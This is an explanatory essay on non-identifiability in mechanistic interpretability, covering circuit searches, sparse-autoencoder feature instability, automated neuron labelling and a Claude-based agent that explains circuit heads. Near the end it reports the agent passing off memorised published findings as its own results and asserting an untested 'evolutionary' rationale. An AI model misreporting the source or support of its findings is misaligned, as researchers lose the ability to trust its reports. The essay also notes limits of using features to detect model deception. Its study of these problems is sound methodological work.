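Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability. An explanation is non-identifiable if another, incompatible explanation passes the same tests and the tests give no reason to prefer either one.

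They studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

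The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so these figures don't translate directly to language models, which learn many tasks together. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

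When several circuits pass, some detail of the automated search determines which one it returns. With ACDC, the result can depend on the order in which it tests the heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled this order within each layer for the indirect-object task, at a fixed threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. Because nobody prefers one numbering of the heads to another, this makes the result unstable without biasing it in any particular direction.

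In their other experiment, they steered the search by penalizing it for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. They obtained two indirect-object circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. A researcher could use the same kind of penalty to steer a search away from any component they would rather not report. The test is lenient because it checks only which of two names scores higher, but many published circuits rely on similar comparisons.

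Small groups of neurons in ordinary language models can have the same problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to his enemy Scar. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from the first step often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

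A good reply to all this is that if interchangeable circuits do the same job, it may not matter which one gets published. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only needs to predict or control behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that some non-identifiability is unavoidable. A circuit can have different valid interpretations at different levels of detail, and if researchers may pick any level, "the same interpretation" means no more than "the same behaviour".

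The reply works for claims about function. In the copying experiment, the core contained a disproportionate share of the heads that other researchers had already linked to copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. A researcher could probably recover this account from many of the 75 circuits.

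It doesn't work for claims about which parts matter. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on a single band. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by cutting connections, or to certify that a head plays no part in a decision, needs to know about the alternatives the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping only the edges that most of them select. That reduces noise, but a majority vote can still favour whichever route the procedure tends to pick.

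### Failures on ordinary prompts

The reply also assumes that the circuits reproduce the model's behavior, and averages can hide prompts where they don't. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three human-found circuits did worst. For each task, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs.

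The Greater-Than circuit's top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. The indirect-object and docstring circuits, however, failed on ordinary prompts. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the indirect-object circuit's was "them".

Part of this came from a stricter test, in which the corrupted prompts could change the place and object as well as the names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the place and object the same, as the original studies had, the average divergence for the indirect-object circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59. But the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Without a formal certificate that covers changes to the dataset, a good average score does not rule out failures like these.

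They noticed that the worst indirect-object prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They offer further evidence for this pattern, but the gender of the names explains their ten worst cases at least as well. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. Only six involve a romantic object, while the other four, including the very worst, involve a basketball. The search for bad cases was automatic, but a person still had to decide what they had in common. New prompts that varied the names and objects separately could test both explanations.

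## Sparse autoencoders: finding features without naming them first

In every circuit study so far, a person chose a behaviour and collected prompts for it before the search began. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher supplies ordinary text and names no concept in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites early examples such as features for DNA sequences and legal terms. SAEs look like the strongest case for the view that automation removes bias, because it is hard for researchers to favour a concept they haven't thought of.

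### What the training objective leaves open

An SAE reads *x*, the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). Its encoder turns *x* into feature strengths *a*, most of which are zero, and its decoder turns those back into an approximation of *x*:

*a* = σ(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec

The SAE learns the weights *W* and *b*, and σ sets low values to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activity might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

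In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. Newer architectures control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token, BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature. None of these objectives measures whether the features are the ones the model itself uses.

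Somebody still has to make several choices before training:

| Choice | Typical values |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Layer 7 of GPT-2 small, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B |
| Training text | Web pages or mixed collections, from 5 million to 10 billion tokens |
| Width of the dictionary | 4,096 to 131,072 features |
| Sparsity | 10 to 2,000 active features per token |
| Architecture | Standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU |
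| Random seed | Any number |

### Same data, different seeds

The seed sets the SAE's random starting weights, and there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

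Features have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and in a wider SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

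Some of the unshared features looked meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary could easily have missed the citation feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found less disagreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, varying only the starting weights. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a narrower dictionary.

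They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depend heavily on the architecture:

| Architecture | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
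| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The standard SAE is the most repeatable but reconstructs the model's activity least accurately. More training improves repeatability only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable features, then groups of unstable ones that were four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Switching off the unstable groups still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to substrings, capital letters or punctuation.

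Unstable features from different seeds span much the same region of the model's activity, though their individual directions differ, just as two people could describe the same flat map with different pairs of axes. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but found different directions within the plane from one seed to the next. This explains how SAEs trained from different seeds can find different features while capturing much the same activity, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

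### When the sparsity setting mixes concepts

Sparsity is a more worrying choice than the seed because a bad setting can make the features systematically wrong. Researchers often treat L0, the average number of active features, as a matter of taste. Lowering it gives simpler descriptions but worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a right value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns mixtures of concepts.

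Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has two features at right angles, A and B, each of strength 1. Half the inputs contain only B and half contain both. The SAE has no bias terms and may use one feature per input:

| Direction the SAE learns | Squared error, B only | Squared error, A and B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B plus half of A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mixture wins, although B is the correct feature.

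Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in simulations. With five true features, two of them active on average, an SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. Features that tended to occur with a common feature absorbed a bit of that feature. Where two features tended not to occur together, one absorbed a negative amount of the other, so a feature for French poetry might include some "not Harry Potter". In a larger simulation with a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73 after training. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

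Real language models don't come with a list of true features, so evidence from them is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much dictionary directions overlap, since directions that mix features should resemble one another. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that level also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, and some features may need a higher L0 than others in the same dictionary.

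This complicates the stability results. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries agree more across seeds when fewer features are active, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a researcher who lowers L0 to get repeatable features may instead be getting repeatable mixtures of features.

### The text behind the dictionary

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

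| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared | Standard features shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs with far fewer tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that more data wouldn't change the features. These percentages may even be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

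An SAE's features also depend on the data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples produced features whose automatic explanations scored better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A researcher who cares most about readable features would therefore choose a different sample, and get a different dictionary, than one who cares most about accurate reconstruction.

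Those experiments all used one collection of web text, so the evidence that subject matter affects the features is more indirect. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where SAEs reconstruct common word sequences better than rare ones. A researcher who trains an SAE on legal documents will therefore probably find more legal features than one who trains on computer code, even without naming any legal concepts in advance.

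### More consistent dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. That is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features recur.

An ordinary SAE can learn unrelated encoder and decoder directions for the same feature. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) forced the inner product of the two directions to equal 1, which narrows the range of solutions training can reach. Dictionaries trained from different seeds became more alike, and reconstruction generally improved.

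Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from SAEs trained with different random seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But features that recur across seeds fire more than twice as often on average as those that don't, so the procedure probably discards some rare concepts as well as noise.

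SAEs can also appear consistent because they share a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of another design, Archetypal SAEs, to every run having begun from the same initialisation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had used the same random seed, so researchers who use the collection inherit that default too. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

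### Dead salmon and random networks

Even a perfectly repeatable feature may reflect the text or the method rather than anything the model learned. One way to check is to run the same analysis on a network without the learned abilities, like Conmy and colleagues' reset networks.

The standard comparison comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a common analysis on the scans. They deliberately didn't correct for testing many places at once, and some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 positive results.

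*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, a language model, given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activity. The usual statistical correction would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't help in harder cases, where an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. The remedy for those is to compare the trained network directly with random ones. Twenty random networks are enough for a 5% test, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

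In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several randomised versions. For each SAE, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen features, and the researchers scored how well the explanations predicted where each feature would fire. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where every word got a fresh random code each time it appeared.

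Features from a random network may score well because the network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on a particular word, and "fires on this word" describes it accurately without being evidence of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. They leave open whether SAEs find something of value in trained models, but argue that high average explanation scores can't show that they do.

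Stability is a better test than explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many of the explanations still scored well.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions had to stay within 37 degrees of their random starting values, which still leaves a lot of room for learning. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE nearly matched an ordinary one on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a single feature that identifies a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Versions with a frozen encoder or decoder did worse on reconstruction, explaining about 60% of the variance against 85%. These results are strong evidence against relying on the usual scores, but weaker evidence that ordinary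 SAE features are arbitrary.

### Several useful dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, without assuming that it lists the model's true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives similar advice and also recommends testing each feature by switching it off, activating it alone, and checking that it affects only the concept it supposedly represents.

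As with interchangeable circuits, this answer is enough when a feature only has to perform a task, such as detecting fraudulent emails. It also applies to much of the instability that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because different directions in the same region can carry the same information.

If many features appear in only one SAE's dictionary, failing to find a feature for deception there is weak evidence that the model has none. This weakens the hope, held by some researchers, that SAEs could list every feature in a model and so support guarantees such as "the model will never lie". Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features have little effect is only partly reassuring, because they measured average effects, and a feature that matters in rare but dangerous situations would barely change an average.

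A dictionary with the wrong sparsity can still mislead someone trying to control a model, even if it is useful for compression. A feature that mixes "French poetry" with "not Harry Potter" may help reconstruction, but strengthening it to make a model write about French poetry will also push the model away from Harry Potter.

### Choosing which features to show

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features, so researchers have to select some, either by hand or with a ranking. That selection can reintroduce their expectations, because a large dictionary contains something resembling almost any concept. If one feature in 1,000 looked like "deception" by chance, a dictionary of 73,728 would contain about 74 such features. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments show that this risk is real. Even with a frozen random encoder, the best single feature for a given concept identified it with 65% accuracy,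 compared with 70% for an ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing.

Published examples are often not typical. For their table of unshared features, Paulo and Belrose chose pairs in which one feature had a very good explanation and the other a very bad one. Korznikov and colleagues took their examples of readable features from the top scorers among 200 random features. Both papers disclose this, and striking examples are a reasonable way to show that such features exist. Heap and colleagues also print a random sample, which gives a better idea of what features are usually like.

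Software can select which features to show a researcher, but a person still has to define what makes a feature interesting. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool called SAEfarer, which ranks features to help a user explore them. In the paper's example, a model sorts news articles into four topics and the SAE has 6,144 features. One ranking favours features that occur in articles the model wrongly labels as business, and another favours those linked to mistakes of any kind. The two rankings can put different features at the top, and the user may never look at the rest.

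Some projects still choose labels before searching for features. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a search through 82,944 features for signs of recurring writing habits. An automated procedure first produced a list of labels from the generated books, and the researchers used those labels to retrieve candidate features. They then tested the candidates by intervening on the model, which guards against false matches. But a feature that matched none of the labels was unlikely to become a candidate.

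Grouping features involves a similar judgement. Paulo and Belrose note that a wide dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones. Suppose such a dictionary has separate features for fines, contract prices and salaries. A researcher studying law might group the first two and report a feature family for legal penalties and obligations, while one studying economics might group all three under money. The dictionary supports both groupings, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer either.

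## A language-model agent that explains circuit components

A circuit search returns a list of components and a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of features, but neither method explains what each component or feature does. Language models now write many of these explanations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for single neurons. GPT-4 reads some passages along with the neuron's activity on each token and writes a short explanation. A language model then predicts the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity.

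OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them "imperfect". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the explanations given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

### What a one-pass label depends on

When a language model interprets a neuron, the researcher still chooses the passages, the prompt and the scoring rule. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on how the choice of passages affects the label. If the explaining model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, it writes a concise, specific label that misses the feature's weaker activity. Labels based on a random sample of activating passages cover more varied contexts.

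Their own experiments measured how far such choices move a label's score. They took SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues used. For detection, a language model guesses from the label which passages activate the feature. For fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. The table gives the intraclass correlation,

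ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance in a single feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that they don't. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
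|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly affected its simulation or detection score, but drawing new examples from the same text changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. This change didn't show up in averages such as Pythia's mean detection score, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

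The labels remained similar by automatic measures, so the examples seem to affect the score more than the label. But those measures are coarse and could miss a one-word change that alters the meaning. The ICC can also be low because the features are about equally easy to explain, which leaves few lasting differences between them. If a researcher prints the ten best-explained features from one draw, chance largely determines which features make the list, though none of this is directional bias.

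The explaining model also matters, but less. *DECODE* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing bad labels. The system collects labels from three language models for each of 16,384 features and measures how far they agree. Two of the three worked from different inputs, so disagreement between them may come from the examples as well as the models.

A scoring rule can also reward something other than the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The software that built the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the inactive passages carry, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8%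 of the time.

Chen found little sign that the language models relied on the number of marks. When Chen removed this cue, the score did not change for the one original scorer that could be rerun. Chen also did not show that any published ranking of features is wrong. But a high score on this test is weak evidence for a label if someone can get a higher score without reading the label.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

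In one-pass labelling, a person decides what evidence the language model sees. Haklay and colleagues let the model gather more evidence for itself. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component of a known circuit at a time with four tools:

- Attention patterns give the amount of attention a head pays to each earlier token.
- The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next word, as if the model stopped there.
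- Activation patching works as in the manual studies, with prompts that the agent chooses.
- A token list gives the position of every token, so that the agent can aim the other tools.

The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round, it proposes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart, often using prompts it wrote. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to reach a final description of a component. Claude then sorts the components into groups by their descriptions, without further experiments.

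In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had called a name mover. In a sentence where Gregory gives something to Joseph, the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph". The agent considered whether the head responded only to giving, picked out anyone who wasn't performing the action, or favoured the first name. It tried other verbs, as in "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", changed the order of the names, and added a third person.

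The agent concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, but doesn't respond to companies in the same role. This conclusion is close to the published account and adds a detail about the head's limits. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments tested.

### What people still supplied

Besides the circuit and the 20 prompts, Haklay and colleagues gave the agent the word position to study, the tools and a long set of instructions. Some of the instructions are ordinary good practice, such as requiring the agent to run patching experiments and to use only results it has actually received.

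Other instructions restrict the answers the agent can give. It must finish with one "unified hypothesis" that covers most of the prompts, which suits a head with one job better than a head with two. The instructions also list two explanations for a patch that has no effect: the component doesn't influence the answer, or both prompts carry the same information. They don't mention that backup components can take over a head's work and hide its importance, as they did with the name movers in GPT-2 small, so the agent could dismiss a head that matters.

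People also supplied the answers for the evaluation, which came from six published circuit studies:

| Task | Published groups | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Indirect object | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
| Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs | GPT-2 small |
| Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 Medium |
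| Entity tracking | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |

In the coloured objects task, the model must recall the colour of an object mentioned earlier, and in the entity tracking task, it must recall which object is in a given box. The first row has 18 heads instead of the original 26 because Haklay and colleagues left out the backup name movers.

The judge, GPT-5, matches each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues count how often it picks the right one. They also measure, without the judge, how closely the agent's groups match the published groups.

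This makes the test partly multiple choice. An accurate description of something the original researchers missed gets no credit for being new. In Greater-Than, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so a component's type is enough to identify its group.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system, which ran the tools on ten of the prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and gave Claude all the results at once. It did about as well as the agent, and neither consistently matched the published explanations. On these tasks, the agent's freedom to choose experiments had no consistent effect on the score. Haklay and colleagues rightly point out that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses more carefully, but more careful testing should also lead to better answers unless the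 right ones are easy to reach without it.

### Disagreements that exposed doubtful labels

Published explanations may be wrong, so comparing the agent's explanations with them has the same weakness as scoring ACDC against circuits found by humans. One earlier study described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

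The original label may still be partly right, because the earlier study described what the head does in indirect-object sentences, and ordinary text is a different test. In addition, a head that attended at random over a long passage would pick the previous token far less than 42% of the time. "Often attends to the previous token" would fit the evidence better than an unqualified label.

The entity-tracking circuit raises more serious doubts. It includes 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention at least half the time. One head did so 2% of the time. Another favoured the correct object in 17% of cases, and its output pointed to a wrong object in 66%. However, replacing a head's value rarely made the correct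 answer more likely, so there is little sign that these heads usually make that answer less likely.

Four of the people who published the entity-tracking circuit also worked on this study. The automated systems' explanations differed from their earlier labels, which led them to test those labels and report the exceptions. This would not have happened if automation only repeated what researchers expected.

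### An agent that already knows the answer

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without experiments or web access. Claude named all 16 heads in five of the six reference groups, by layer and number, and described what each group does. Its only errors in those lists were two extra heads in the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also described much of the circuit from memory, but it made more mistakes and credited the work to Anthropic.

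This creates a new source of bias. An agent trained on the literature can present the field's earlier conclusions as its own findings, even when the person running it has no expectations. Ten teams using the same model might then agree because they all relied on what it had memorized, just as they might agree because they shared a default. The evaluation could also reward an agent for repeating the literature, since it would score a point for giving the published label for the Pythia head and might lose one for reporting its own inconsistent results.

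The problem is easy to overlook because Claude never said during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original terminology. The one-shot system did use the phrase "name mover" for head 9 in layer 9. On entity tracking, Claude said that it didn't know the published circuit, but it still guessed a broadly similar procedure from one example. Because so few tasks are well studied, a plausible guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

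To find out whether Claude relied on this memory, Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experimental results mattered. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled one. If it were reciting the literature, its accuracy should hardly change as α rises. For both systems, accuracy changed little below α = 0.7 but fell substantially above it.

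The flat part of the curve could come from memory, or the systems could have recovered the true pattern from noisy results. An invented example shows how. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name and spreads the rest thinly over many words. Shuffling usually moves the 0.8 to another word, chosen at random for each prompt:

| α | Attention on the right name | Attention on the random word |
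|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.7, the random word gets more attention than the right name, but the random word changes from prompt to prompt while the right name still gets 0.24. Anyone who compared ten prompts could still find the pattern.

The fall above 0.7 is good evidence that Claude was not just reciting from memory. It may still have relied on memory when the evidence was ambiguous. A sharper test would show the agent one head's results labelled with another head's number and check which role it reported. The results would then conflict with what the agent remembered, whereas noise only makes them less clear.

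### Swapping heads instead of consulting the literature

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that control what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is then

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

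where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after the swap.

A silhouette score then measures how well a set of groups fits these distances. Each head's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The average over all heads is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and below zero when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

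| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

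The agent's average beats random grouping on every task, so its groups reflect something about the model. It falls well short of the published groups on three tasks and comes close on the other two. The published groups don't score very highly either, and their score for coloured objects is barely above zero. The measure may be part of the reason, since two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded inputs and still not be interchangeable.

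The agent's best run scored higher than the published groups on three of the five tasks, but this comparison favours the agent because it had 15 attempts against one published answer. Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times. The scores varied a lot between attempts; on acronyms, the mean was −0.02, the standard deviation was 0.17 and the best score was 0.30.

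With this much variation, a researcher could run the agent several times and keep the run that looks right, which would reintroduce their expectations. Haklay and colleagues suggest choosing the run with the best swap score instead. This is still selection, but it follows an explicit rule that doesn't depend on what anyone hoped to find.

### Checking an agent's research with another agent

The swap score tests groups of heads, but a research agent also writes code, reports numbers and draws conclusions. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check all of these. It looks for three things:

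- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session that can't see the original report gets the same results.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds on at least one new example or model.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten by people. Half of the agents' projects were replications of known results, and half were on open questions. MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers had found and reported 51 more. When Bai and colleagues withheld the code or stopped MechEvalAgent from running it, agreement fell to about 45%.

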